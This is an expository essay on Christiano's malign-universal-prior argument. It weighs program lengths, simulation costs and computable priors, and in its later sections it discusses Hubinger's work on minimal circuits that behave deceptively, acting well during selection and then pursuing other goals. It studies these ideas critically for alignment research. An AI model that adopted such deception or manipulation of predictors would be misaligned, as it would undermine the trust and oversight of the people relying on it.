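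The gap is smaller in a classical universe. With the commenter's 821 bits for place and time, the honest program takes 3,321 bits, and the simulators have a 321-bit advantage if they serve only one user. If the reading rule could already list the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived, the pointer would take only 37 bits, and the honest program would have a 463-bit advantage even if the simulators served only one user.

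The number of users also depends on whether people copy the devices they use to consult the prior. If anyone who finds such a device can copy it freely, the number of users rises towards the number of observers, log₂(N/n) falls towards zero, and the two programs are nearly equal in length except for A and the difference between C and R. Mass copying would therefore give an ordinary user in the worked case real protection. One user who asks many unrelated questions has the same effect as many users, since each question needs its own message. Copies consulted with identical data don't add to the effect, because the same message works for all of them.

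Copying protects the first user much less. The simulators can divide their weight unequally, and if they reserve half of it for whoever finds the oracle first, that user's code takes one bit however many copies follow. Steiner makes an exception for the first person in a universe to come across the oracle and use it for a decision that affects everything afterwards, especially if that person has never heard of the argument and can be expected to trust the answer. Copying gives the least protection to the decisions that simulators would most want to influence. Even so, every branch where anyone finds an oracle has its own first user, so the code still has to select the branch.

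### A better honest program

The table also overstates how long the honest program needs to be. Instead of a pointer of 10^8 bits, it could contain a direct instruction to find someone who is using this prior for an important decision. Christiano expects that the program we want to win probably works this way.

Suppose the instruction takes 1,500 bits. The honest program for a single user is then 4,000 bits long, and the simulators' lead shrinks from a hundred million bits to a thousand. If the instruction took less than 500 bits, the honest program would be shorter. Christiano expects it to be longer because he thinks describing the reference machine takes more bits than describing the simplest universes. That is a reason to think the instruction is longer than A, but he doesn't give a length for the instruction or for A.

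*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reaches nearly the same comparison through different reasoning. Wyeth first rejected the argument because Adversaria, the simulators' universe, also needs a pointer to the user's planet, and so seemed to have no advantage. But the simulators would only want to influence decision-makers, so most of the pointer takes no extra bits to specify. The honest program could just as well take its observations from inside a star or a dust cloud, so it needs extra bits to specify that its sensors belong to a robot or a brain. Which program is shorter then depends on how those extra bits compare with the length of Adversaria's physics.

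Wyeth doesn't know which is larger but argues that the honest program can't be much longer than the simulators' program. Intelligent life pervades Adversaria, so given Adversaria's physics, defining intelligence takes few extra bits. An honest program could therefore run Adversaria just to get this definition, then use it to find the user's planet. (Strictly speaking, the program would no longer be free of simulators, but they wouldn't supply the data.) At worst, this adds slightly more than A to the honest program's length, and the simulators' program already includes A. An honest program could borrow whatever finer test the simulators use to choose among intelligent beings in the same way.

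If this is right, the simulators can't have a huge advantage on the pointer, however rare users are. Their advantage is limited to the bits needed to extract the definition, plus whatever they save by choosing a good channel. I find the reasoning persuasive as a limit, but "a little more" may be an understatement, because nobody knows how long an instruction would have to be to extract a usable definition of intelligence from a universe full of life.

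### Simulators who share our physics

The simulators' universe need not be simpler than the user's. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, makes this case in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Let Adversaria and Predictoria, the user's universe, have the same deterministic laws P and different starting states. Write K(x | y) for the number of bits needed to describe x for someone who already has y. The two lengths are

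real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting state | P) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting state | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest).

No term in the second line has to be much larger than the one above it. Adversaria's technology and its plans for interference add nothing to the program's length, because they develop from its starting state under the same laws. To make the pointers comparable, Wei Dai imagines each simulation as a full-scale physical copy of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. One such copy would have about the same weight as the original. A civilisation that had colonised its universe might run a trillion copies, which together would outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or 40 bits.

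Matolcsi describes the same tradeoff in general terms. Simulators can outweigh the real world by running many simulations, or by running perhaps just one in a place with a very short description. A trillion copies with ordinary pointers carry about as much weight as one copy whose pointer is 40 bits shorter. Matolcsi finds it odd to give a moment more weight because it is easy to point to. A friend of Matolcsi's gave the example of the hottest object in the known universe, which humans created and which makes anyone near it easier to specify. A user who put the camera next to such a landmark would also shorten the honest program's pointer.

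Wei Dai's version also answers the pigeonhole objection. He assumes that civilisations which reach Predictoria's stage are fairly likely to run such simulations. If one in a thousand does, and each runs a trillion simulations of civilisations drawn from the same population, the average civilisation has a billion simulated copies. The number of simulators grows in proportion to the number of users, so the number of users cancels out. The reviewer who raised the objection had noticed that users and simulators might be living in the same program, since both need universes that allow enormous computations.

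This argument needs a stronger assumption about behaviour than the standard one, which requires only one suitable universe. A sizeable share of civilisations must acquire the means to copy whole planets and choose to use them in this way. If only one in a trillion did, the real Predictoria and its copies would be evenly matched.

Simulations that outnumber the original Predictoria also don't change a prediction by their number alone. Wyeth observes that a complete theory of a simulated Predictoria must specify when Adversaria interferes. Suppose the simulators have a million equally tempting moments to choose from and interfere at one of them in each simulation. At any given moment, all but about a millionth of the simulations will carry on as normal, so the user should be almost certain that normal physics will continue, even if they are almost sure they live in a simulation. The simulators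 can avoid this problem if a few moments stand out as pivotal, and a crucial use of the prior may be one of them.

### What else Adversaria needs

Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw and lists its requirements, some of which directly affect program length. Adversaria must be simple, and its intelligent life must evolve rather than be specified in the program. If the program specified intelligence, the honest program could use the same specification to point directly at the user, and Adversaria would be unnecessary.

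Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time in Adversaria's history may take many bits, as Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, noticed. The program could instead wait until intelligent life has spread, but then it would again need to include a definition of intelligence. Christiano's suggestion of using a large round number for the time step works only if the simulators can still control the channel at that step, which depends on how long their physics lets a civilisation last.

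Other items on the list lower the probability that a suitable universe does what the argument requires. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing places they can have no causal contact with, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They must have a lot of computing power to spare. They may have to coordinate with rival simulators, which could be hard because no computable universe contains an oracle for the prior that they could use to predict one another. The user's universe must be computable too, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations before reaching the right one. The user must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

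We can convert each of these demands into bits by estimating what fraction of simple universes would meet it. If all eight were independent and one universe in ten met each, the simulators would lose about 27 bits, which is a small loss when the programs' lengths differ by hundreds of bits. They would lose far more if almost no simple universe could meet one of the demands, and the demand for computing power is the most likely to be that hard to meet. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and that even if every demand were met, Adversaria would have no drastic advantage over the alternatives.

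### The channel against the reading rule

Once the number of users is large, or the honest program finds the user efficiently, most of the remaining difference in program length is C − R, where C is for the simulators' channel and R is for the honest reading rule. The worked case sets C − R to zero. Steiner expects the simulators to have a small advantage here, while Kosoy, who attributes the whole problem to bridge rules, expects a very large one.

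The difference can reverse the result. Suppose Xu's 16 bytes, or 128 bits, replace the 2,500 bits for the simulators' laws and channel, and the honest program stays the same. If every observer is a user, the simulators' program now takes 100,000,628 bits, which makes it 1,872 bits shorter than the honest program instead of 500 bits longer. Most of the change comes from the channel, which takes about 16 bits instead of 2,000.

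Christiano thinks the simulators win this comparison by a huge margin, because they choose their channel and the camera's builders did not. He challenged a critic to describe any plausible rule for reading a camera's data, expecting that he could find a simpler rule for reading something a sophisticated civilisation controls. He did concede that the camera exists earlier in history, when the world contains fewer interesting things, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" is more likely to select the camera.

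The critic argued that the simulators can't know how the machine running their universe produces its output. In the critic's example, the machine has ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, all in binary. That gives 80 situations in which it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, and so 3^80 possible output tables. The simulators can't work out which table is correct from anything they observe, and a single guess would be right with a probability of about 2^(−127). Christiano replied that none of those tables would extract data from a camera either. The machine would need many more states to do that, and among the rules with those additional states, he expects far more to read something the simulators can control than to read a camera. He added that the simulators can ignore the vast majority of tables, which output nothing intelligible, and cover many of the rest simultaneously.

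This is as close as the debate has come to deriving the term. Nobody has written out a reading rule for a camera and a channel for a civilisation on the same reference machine and counted the bits in each, even for a toy universe such as the Game of Life. The other terms are no better founded, since nobody has presented a short program that produces intelligent life, estimated what fraction of observers consult the prior, or measured the length of the shortest instruction for finding one who does. Steiner's remaining 15 percent of doubt is mostly about the program without simulators, because a clever encoding of physics centred on the observer might be shorter than any encoding people have thought of so far.

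## Can the simulators afford to simulate us?

A program's running time has no effect on its weight in the Solomonoff prior, so a universe whose inhabitants run trillions of simulations gets the same weight as one with an equally short program whose inhabitants run none. But the inhabitants have to build and power the computers, and give up other uses of those resources. If they decide that influencing a distant user isn't worth the resources, their program never outputs the user's data, so it can't affect the user's predictions, however short it is.

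In 2018, a critic objected to Christiano that simulators might prefer to use their resources on something they wanted directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Simulators presumably care about many things besides the prior, and influencing it would take a lot of work. They would have to run all kinds of universes to find the ones they care about, search those for people using the prior to make momentous decisions, and perhaps study their own universe to choose an output channel. In return they would get a "measly" influence over somebody's beliefs, since rival simulators would be competing for it.

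### The price of an accurate copy

Whether simulating us takes too much computation depends on how much computing power the simulators have. Christiano replied that the relevant universes are the largest 1 percent or so in the prior. Small universes may be unable to run ours, but that doesn't matter if some inhabitants of very large universes take an interest in small ones. And a universe vastly larger than ours doesn't necessarily have a longer program. He admitted that the question was complicated and that his original post had not argued the point.

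The simulators may also be able to leave out most of the user's universe. Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent machine that people consult for predictions. To deceive it, the simulators would need to simulate only the machine and its inputs. Matolcsi calls this a solipsist simulation and expects it to require little computation. Even simulating all of humanity on Earth would require little computation relative to the stakes of a decision that shapes the future of an entire universe. One commenter doubted that so little computation would be enough, because the simulation would have to be detailed, convincing and self-consistent.

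In the standard argument, the simulators must reproduce one particular user's data bit for bit, and they lose weight whenever they are unsure of a bit. Suppose their model of the user's surroundings assigns a probability of 99 percent to each bit that the camera records. They then lose log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, for each recorded bit, which adds up to 14,500 bits over a million bits of recording. If the user's universe is deterministic, a program that computes it directly and exactly has no such loss. The simulators' loss would then wipe out an advantage of a few hundred or even a few thousand bits in program length.

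So an approximation that saves compute may be useless, and an exact simulation may require running the user's universe from its beginning. Christiano thought that exact simulation, rather than finding users, was the hardest part of the simulators' job. He conceded that this difficulty might make the true prior benign once it is updated on real data. But he did not think it would help a user who can only reason about the prior, because such a user can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can.

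Another of Matolcsi's readers suggested deliberately making the simulators' job harder. Someone who suspects they are in a solipsist simulation could stand under a tree and let a decision depend on which side of their face the first falling leaf hits. Weather is chaotic, so predicting the decision would require simulating the whole Earth. Matolcsi answered that the simulators could use a random number generator and lose nothing. That seems right if they only want to fool people in roughly the user's position. If they have to match one user's recorded data, each leaf they guess halves their weight, so a hundred leaves carry a penalty of 100 bits. A program that simulates the real universe needs no extra bits for the leaves if that universe is deterministic, but it would need them if quantum events determined where the leaves fell.

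### A user whom no program can simulate

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist argues that more computing power would not let the simulators simulate anyone who really uses the Solomonoff prior. In the standard argument, the simulators search other universes for such people. But no algorithm computes the prior, so anyone who really uses it lives in a universe that no algorithm can run. The simulators live inside a program, so they can't simulate such a universe. If they search only the universes they can run, they will find only people who use some computable substitute for the prior.

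The simulators affect the true prior through their actions, but they can't work out which effects they would like. They can study a computable substitute, but then someone has to show that their actions also affect the substitute, and that what they learn from it applies to the true prior. According to nostalgebraist, presentations of the argument never address this, and casually describe simulating universes in which someone "uses" the prior without explaining where the approximation comes in.

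A computable substitute has its own difficulty. One respondent understands the approximation as the user running every program shorter than some limit for some fixed number of steps. Those programs include the simulators' own. To watch the user at work, the simulators must therefore simulate the user's universe, the user's computer inside it, and a copy of their own universe inside that computer. This copy runs more slowly than the original, because the original must also simulate irrelevant galaxies and all the user's other programs.

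Suppose the user's computer reads the output channel at tick 10^15 of the simulators' universe, and the nested copy advances one tick for every thousand ticks of the original. The simulators won't see the reading until tick 10^18 at the earliest, which is far too late to write anything to the channel. Faster computers would shorten the delay but couldn't remove it, because a universe that contains anything besides the simulation will always run ahead of its own copy.

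There may be a way around this, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. The simulators could skip the slow simulation and infer what the user will do later. Guessing the channel might be easy, because a user who has read from one place will probably read from it again. Deciding what to write would be much harder, since the simulators would have to forecast the user's world over what may be an extremely long time. (A user who needs answers soon would also have reason to prefer fast programs, and the simulators' program is slow.)

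Nostalgebraist sees a more general difficulty behind both of these. If one candidate in a search understood the search well enough to steer it, the searcher could discard the others and just use that one. The malign prior argument requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Such a gap may exist, but nostalgebraist thinks the whole argument depends on it and had not seen anyone discuss it.

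### Predicting without simulating

One respondent thought such gaps were common. They gave the example of one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess which signals the government trusts and where the other nine are weak without replicating the government or the experts. Someone else objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to predict people who are also predicting everyone else. The first respondent replied that this is just a game in which everyone moves at once, and that people can play such games well.

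Another commenter tried to show how the regress could stop, using an example in which several people have to find the volume of a pyramid from different measurements. Anyone who is good at geometry and knows what kind of measurements the others have can work out which of them will find the exact volume and what bounds the rest will reach, without modeling anyone's thoughts. Simulators might similarly reason about which kinds of universes are common, what lives in them and how it would behave. The commenter called this speculative and knew of no proof that it would work. The argument also depends on everyone being perfectly skilled, because predicting mistakes would require modeling the details of particular minds.

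A user who reasons about the prior in this abstract way might even be an easier target. According to one answer to nostalgebraist, the simulators can simulate the user's reasoning, which is fast and contains no running copy of their universe. The more accurate the reasoning, the more control it gives them. This removes the lag, but it also drops the assumption that the user has the true values of the prior.

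Another answer is that the simulators could have an influence without knowing anything about the user. Suppose people in a simple universe with a centre they can reach leave a plaque there saying that the answer to all questions is Spongebob. Anyone outside who simulates this universe and looks at its centre will see the plaque. The example shows that people can leave messages for readers they know nothing about. But a plaque doesn't reproduce anyone's camera recording, so a user who had already conditioned on one would have discarded the program that outputs the plaque. The simulators therefore need the user's data before they can have any influence.

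The respondent who used the ten experts also argued that we can ignore the details of the approximation. Competent simulators would make it as good as they could, and theorists often study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later. In reply, nostalgebraist said that in physics a tiny effect sometimes makes only a tiny difference to the result, but sometimes changes it completely. For example, the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost no space but is crucial for predicting the forces on the wing. An approximate prior contains simulators who use a cruder approximation, which contains simulators who use a still cruder one, and the errors might build up from level to level.

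Suppose each level adds an error of 1 percent and also inherits some multiple of the error from the level below. If the multiple is one half, the total never exceeds 2 percent, however many levels there are. If it is 1.1, the total passes 98 percent after 25 levels. The respondent thought a multiple below one more likely and gave the example of a chess program that has to model an opponent who is modeling it. Such a program can play well even if it treats moves deeper in the calculation as random. Nobody has estimated the multiple for simulators and the prior. Nostalgebraist also doubts that the error at a single level could be small, because no single program can approximate the prior as closely as one likes.

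The person who gave the chess example suggested reflective oracles as a more general solution. A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. It stays consistent by answering at random when any definite answer would turn out to be wrong. If a machine asks for its own next bit and then outputs the opposite, the oracle answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Christiano worked on these devices, which the respondent took as a sign that he had seen the problem of self-reference.

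One critic in the thread feared that simulators who depended on such an oracle could send only random noise. If they act against its prediction, the only consistent answer is a coin toss. If they go along with it, many answers may be consistent, and nothing determines which one they get. The respondent answered that a few consistent outcomes can still carry a lot of information. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, 99 of the 100 bits are settled. The critic accepted that the oracle can sometimes narrow the possibilities, but the remaining bit could be the one that matters to the user's decision, and the simulators don't choose it. The critic wanted a formal model but expected it to be hard to set up.

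The simulators' motive is also in question if the users live in computable universes. Users and simulators are then the same kind of being, all trying to work out which program they are in, and nostalgebraist asks why simulators would spend resources making this harder for beings like themselves. Everyone would be better off if nobody tampered. A lone defector wouldn't gain much either, because users who reason about what simulators do in general never look at any particular simulator. (A user with the true values of the prior would be affected by the defector.) The other person in this exchange answered that the victims only need to be naive. Some may act on their best guess about where they are without asking whether that hypothesis contains anyone who wants to manipulate them. Nobody knows how many such users exist.

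Another respondent thought nostalgebraist was basically right, but would have called the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. Whether the prior is malign depends on how the user accesses something uncomputable, or on what sort of approximation they have. Matolcsi, by contrast, thinks uncomputability is basically irrelevant, because the simulators could live in universes like ours and run more simulations, while the user's machine makes reasonable guesses about them. But this argument gives up the idealised user who has the true values, and relies on counting simulations instead of on short programs.

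### Stopping at the first query

Two years before nostalgebraist asked the question, Charlie Steiner described a more specific hypothetical in which the user's universe is computable except for a Solomonoff oracle, a device that returns exact values of the prior. A commenter elsewhere imagined a similar case in which an app appears on your phone and predicts the next bit of any file you give it, while the rest of the world follows its normal rules.

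Everything that happens before the first query is then computable. The simulators run the user's universe until just before someone first consults the oracle, note the data that person will enter, and stop. They can then write their message without computing the prior.

This also deals with the lag in some computable universes. Steiner allows for a user who has no oracle but has a great deal of computing power and is willing to pause everything else while running an approximation that includes the simulators' program. The simulators can stop their simulation just before the approximation starts, so the simulation never contains a copy of their own universe. They still have to estimate how long the user will run each program, because the user won't receive the message if they stop the simulators' program before the channel is read.

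To choose a continuation, the simulators need to know how each option would affect the user's universe. They can find out by inserting each possible answer and running the simulation from that point. If the answer is a single bit, this takes two runs, and they can compare the results without forecasting.

A second query is harder for the simulators because the user's later data depend on the oracle's first answer. Steiner's solution is for the simulators to prepare a message for every possible answer. For each bit of the oracle's output that they can't predict, they add one bit to the code that marks the start of their message. Ten unpredictable bits would require 1,024 messages, each with a code 10 bits longer. The honest program can't compute the oracle's output either, so it has to store the same 10 bits. Both programs' prior weights fall by a factor of 1,024, so the odds between them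 don't change.

The simulators may even have an advantage over honest programs. If their program already dominates the prior for the user's data, the oracle's predictions mostly reflect what they chose to output, so they can keep predicting the user through further queries without storing each answer in their program. An honest program would have to store the answers or run the simulators' universe as well. However, other programs also hold some weight, so the simulators can't know the oracle's exact values and would still find it hard to predict a user whose behaviour depends on the hundredth decimal place.

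Steiner's method keeps the code short but does not limit the computation. The number of runs doubles with each unpredictable bit, so 20 bits require about a million runs of the user's universe, and 100 bits require more than 10^30. Steiner can ignore this because the simulators in the example have unlimited computing power. Simulators with limited computing power would have to concentrate on the most likely answers, or on users who make their important decision at the first query.

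### How cheap could simulation become?

Whether a powerful enough kind of computation would let the simulators use arbitrarily few resources depends on where the reduction comes from. The replies to nostalgebraist don't show that it would. One says the argument fails "for different reasons than people think", but links to the reasons instead of giving them.

The most ordinary way to save computation is to use one simulation many times. Christiano's simulators already do this when they broadcast one result on many channels, and one run of a universe also reveals every user in it. Matolcsi also describes simulators that run the whole Earth once and then start many short branches at the moments that interest them, without repeating the earlier history.

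Sharing a run among a thousand users in a universe cuts the compute per user to a thousandth, but if the simulators divide their weight equally, each user's share of it also falls to a thousandth. Low compute per user is therefore most likely where the simulators have the least influence on each user. They avoid this only if a few users matter much more than the rest, and then influencing those few must justify nearly all the compute for the run.

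The simulators could save much more computation if the laws of their universe ran programs for them. For example, the Game of Life could have an added rule that whenever a row of cells spells out a program, the universe runs it for 10^(10^100) steps and displays the result at the next tick. The reference machine would do all that work between ticks, but the inhabitants would wait only one tick. The rule makes the program for the universe longer, since it has to include an interpreter for the inhabitants' programs and a description of the number of steps. That number is short to write, but a few hundred extra bits could decide whether the program outweighs the honest program.

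Any particular finite simulation takes only one tick in some universe of this kind, but no single computable universe can run every finite simulation that quickly. If every program that ever finished did so within one tick, the inhabitants could tell whether any program halts by waiting one tick, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. So the simulators' universe must have some limit on how quickly it can run programs, and it still can't run a copy of itself faster than it runs.

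Time loops are a more physical example. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that leads back to its own starting point. In a model by the physicist David Deutsch, the state that enters the loop must match the state that comes out, but it may be a mixture of possibilities. A traveller who goes back to prevent their own journey causes no contradiction if they make the journey with a probability of one half. A programmer can use the matching requirement to solve a problem by arranging that only a state containing the right answer would be consistent. Scott Aaronson and John Watrous, in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008), proved that a computer with access to such a loop can solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE if its running time and the number of bits it sends round the loop are polynomial (growing no faster than some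 fixed power of the size of the problem). An ordinary computer can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory, but may need an enormous amount of time.

Such loops would therefore save the simulators time but not space. Simulators who wanted to track every electron on Earth would still need somewhere to store Steiner's 10^51 bits. But an ordinary program can do anything these loops can do if it runs for long enough, so the prior can still include programs for universes with loops of this limited kind, because it doesn't penalize long running times.

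If the simulators have any of these advantages, the objection that simulating us takes too much computing power is much weaker. But simulation then becomes easier for every other purpose too. When it takes a lot of computing power, perhaps only one civilisation in a thousand simulates a given user, and it does so to tamper. When it takes little, each of the thousand might also run a thousand simulations for historical research or entertainment. Only about one simulation in a million would then involve tampering, so a user who learned that they were in a simulation would learn very little about why. One of Matolcsi's commenters goes further and says that, since computing power is useful for almost any goal, being simulated reveals almost nothing about the simulators' values.

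These harmless simulations would dilute the tampering less in the standard argument than in Matolcsi's. A program that read a historian's simulation off an ordinary computer would need a long pointer, whereas simulators who want to influence the prior choose a simple channel. Still, if simulation takes few resources, more groups with other purposes can also write to the simple channels.

### Simulators with oracles

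The remaining possibility is that the simulators themselves have a halting oracle, an imagined device that tells whether any given program will ever stop. They could use it to calculate the values of the prior to any accuracy. To check whether the probability of a string exceeds one half, they would write a program that keeps adding up the weights of programs that output the string and stops if the total passes one half. They would then ask the oracle whether this program halts, and narrow the range by repeating this with other thresholds. They could follow a user through any number of queries without preparing for every possible answer.

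But no program in the Solomonoff prior can run their universe. If one could, an ordinary computer could run it and read off the oracle's answers, which would again contradict Turing's result. A program could store a finite list of answers compactly. For a million halting questions fixed in advance, 20 bits are enough to record how many of the programs halt. The computer can then run all of them until that many have stopped, at which point it knows the rest never will. But the program would reproduce the simulators' universe only for as long as its inhabitants asked questions on the list.

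Including universes with a working halting oracle would require a wider prior, one that sums over programs for machines with such an oracle. Simulators in those universes could understand users of the ordinary Solomonoff prior perfectly but couldn't influence them, because the ordinary prior doesn't include the simulators' universe. They could influence users of the wider prior but couldn't compute its values, because their oracle can't answer halting questions about machines with the same oracle. Giving the simulators a stronger oracle would only move nostalgebraist's problem up another level. Reflective oracles would let simulators and users share a level, but as nostalgebraist points out, a prior over machines that can consult a reflective oracle is no longer the Solomonoff prior.

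## Does the argument carry over to priors that can be computed?

The exact Solomonoff prior can't be computed, so the argument matters in practice only if it also applies to priors that can be. The simulators need a great deal of computation, so a prior that limits computation looks like an obvious defence. But a computable prior also gives the simulators one advantage, because its user can live in a universe that a program can simulate.

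### Two ways to limit running time

After Schmidhuber objected that the Solomonoff prior ignores running time, he proposed an alternative, the speed prior. In its simplest form (his own formula differs in detail), a program p that takes t steps to produce the data gets the weight

2^(−ℓ(p)) ÷ t = 2^(−(ℓ(p) + log₂ t)).

Each doubling of the running time therefore halves a program's weight, just as making the program one bit longer does. This makes the prior computable. Programs that need more than 2^k steps together hold at most 2^(−k) of the weight, so one can stop running programs after 2^k steps and know how large the remaining error could be.

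Cut-off induction instead considers only programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps. Within those limits, it ignores running time, just as the Solomonoff prior does. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) defines a version that also limits memory. This version gives equal weight to every string of exactly N bits, but it still favors simple programs. If a program needs only k bits, the other N − k bits can be anything, so 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings run that program. Its share of the weight is 2^(−k), as in the Solomonoff prior.

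A computable prior can still be impractical to compute. To include Xu's 16-byte universe, N would have to be at least 128, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 strings of that length. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need more than ten trillion years to run each of them for one step.

The choice of reference machine may also matter more for computable priors than for the Solomonoff prior. Bushnaq shows that his cut-off version keeps a rough form of the invariance theorem, provided the second machine has some extra time and memory for emulating the first. Neth argues that computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior do not always converge with one another as the data grow, so users can't rely on more data to correct a bad choice of machine.

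### What a universe costs

Suppose the simulators' program has to run their universe for 2^200 steps (about 1.6 × 10^60) before its first useful output. The speed prior penalizes the program by 200 bits. Cut-off induction removes all of its weight if T = 2^100 but leaves its weight unchanged if T = 2^250.

An extra 200 bits may not change the result, because the honest program could be running a universe too. In the earlier example, the simulators' program took about 3,000 bits, and an honest program with a direct instruction for finding important users took 4,000. If the honest program needs 2^190 steps, the totals become 3,200 and 4,190 bits, and the simulators' lead shrinks from 1,000 bits to 990. Their program will often be slower, since it may have to run the user's universe inside their own, but even a millionfold slowdown adds only about 20 bits.

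The speed prior gives more help to a program that doesn't run a universe at all. Suppose a third program models only the camera and its surroundings and takes 2^40 steps. This gives it a 160-bit advantage over the simulators, so it starts ahead of them if it is shorter than 3,160 bits. But a quick model makes mistakes. If it assigns a probability of 99 percent to each bit the camera records, while the simulators reproduce the recording exactly, it loses that advantage after about 11,000 bits of data, or 1.4 kilobytes. A long recording can outweigh the logarithmic penalty because the penalty is fixed, while the losses from prediction errors grow with the data.

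However, 2^200 steps would run only a small universe. Updating all 10^185 Planck volumes of the observable universe for 10^62 Planck times takes about 2^821 steps, a penalty of 821 bits. The penalty for simulating quantum physics could be far larger. With the best known general methods, an ordinary computer's running time grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the penalty could approach one bit per particle. For the 10^51 electrons on Earth, that penalty would exceed any difference in program length considered so far. Every program that ran our physics exactly would lose nearly all its weight, whether or not it contained simulators, and the prediction would depend on programs that approximated our physics.

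Most premises of the standard argument survive under the speed prior, but several become harder to satisfy. Short programs still run universes in which life evolves, and the inhabitants still have the same motives and can still look for channels and users. But they no longer have unlimited time to spread. Christiano's trick of starting to read the channel at a very large round number also works less well, because 10^100 takes few bits to write but the speed prior adds a penalty of 332 bits for waiting that many steps. It is therefore much less certain that the simulators keep enough weight. They would also have less reason to serve a user of the speed prior, because the influence update favours users whose prior gives the simulators' universe a lot of weight.

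Under cut-off induction with a small T, the first premise fails. No program runs long enough for life to evolve, so there is nobody to find a channel or choose a user. If the user sets T high enough for a program to simulate a universe where life evolves, all the premises still hold, and running time makes no difference to the result.

### Reasoning about a universe without running it

Simulators might influence a program that doesn't contain any. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor (2017) imagines people using an inductor (a program that learns to predict from data) to predict what someone will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. Aliens elsewhere in the universe have built zoos, Taylor's term for physical copies of Earth like those Wei Dai imagines, and alter what the person in each one writes. If there are many zoos, a predictor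 that can't determine which Earth it is on may predict the altered message.

Predicting a person shouldn't require thinking about aliens. A speed prior seems to discourage programs from doing so, because simulating an alien zoo means simulating the large universe around it, which takes many steps. Taylor doubts that this is enough, because a program could instead represent the person's surroundings and use general reasoning to estimate the probability that they are in a zoo. Such a program could be both short and fast. If the reasoning took 2^50 steps, the speed prior would penalize it by 50 bits, whereas it might penalize a full simulation of the universe by hundreds.

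One commenter didn't see how an Earth with interfering aliens could ever get more weight than the same Earth without them, since the program would surely have to simulate the aliens to know what message they would send. The commenter wondered whether Taylor meant that the many possible zoos, each with about as much weight as the real Earth, would together outweigh it.

That is the more plausible reading, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A reasoner can predict that someone will interfere without knowing how. To shift the user's prediction towards a particular message, the reasoner also needs some idea of what the aliens want. If that idea is vague, it will spread its probability over many messages. Taylor's example therefore shows a way around the time penalty, but not that a fast program could predict the aliens well enough to shift the user's prediction much.

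### A fast program that finds a slow one

A time penalty might also fail for a reason unrelated to other universes. A fast program could search for a second program, run it and output the result. If the search selected programs more for simplicity than for speed, the penalty on the first program would do little to control which program the search found.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) develops this idea in response to an open problem from Christiano, who had conjectured that the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve deception. A deceptive program behaves well while someone is selecting programs, in order to be selected, and then pursues a different goal. Unlike a well-meaning program, it has to keep checking whether the selection is over. This takes extra time, so a strong enough preference for speed should eliminate it.

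Hubinger measures speed by the size of a circuit, a fixed network of simple logical operations, and asks what the smallest circuit for a task would do. His argument has three steps:

1. For some large collection of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever examples come with them, the smallest circuit that performs well enough searches for a good model and then runs it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the model it finds is deceptive.
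3. One can combine the collection into a single task by having the environment pick one of the original tasks at random. The same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, so the smallest circuit for a single task can produce deceptive behaviour.

The circuit searches for a good model and isn't itself malign, but the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. Hubinger adds that if real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, a fast learner will have to favor simple models somewhat. His argument would then lead back to the claim that simplicity priors are malign.

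Almost all the difficulty is in the first two steps. A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other property, and that it doesn't use the assumption about searching either. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is also deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said the story about searching was his reason for thinking that such a collection exists.

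Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would need to search for a solution, since it could already contain one. People use machine learning to classify images because they can't write down a direct solution, but a direct solution would be faster. The circuit might be an enormous lookup table, or a set of good rules of thumb with a test at the start to decide which rules apply. Hubinger replied that a table becomes too large as the number of tasks grows. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, for which he found it hard to imagine a better method than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected direct rules to beat a general search.

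Neither of them settled which kinds of task require a search. Hubinger also warned that the smallest circuit is not the same as the program a speed prior favours. The difference matters a great deal for the original hope that the extra checking would eliminate deceptive programs. One unnecessary operation is enough to disqualify a candidate for the smallest circuit, but under a logarithmic penalty, a deceptive program that runs 1 percent longer loses only about 0.014 bits.

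The disagreement continued in 2022. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that penalties on time and length together generally work against deception, and doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof. A review, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, describes the hope that a sharp speed penalty might "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception needs, but answers it with Hubinger's argument that sufficiently varied tasks favour programs that learn. Hubinger concluded only that a time penalty can't be the whole solution, and left open whether it could be part of one.

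### Can a cut-off predictor have goals?

In 2025, a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed replacing the Solomonoff prior with cut-off induction. It is easier to reason about, and its total expected error still exceeds that of any program within the limits by no more than that program's description length. The commenter mostly used this version to think about advanced AI and saw no sign that it would behave badly.

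A critic replied that the time limit would usually exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because they take an enormous amount of computation to run. The programs that met the limit would be whatever a brute-force search happened to find, rather than scientific hypotheses in the usual sense. One of them might be a more efficient inductor with a better prior of its own.

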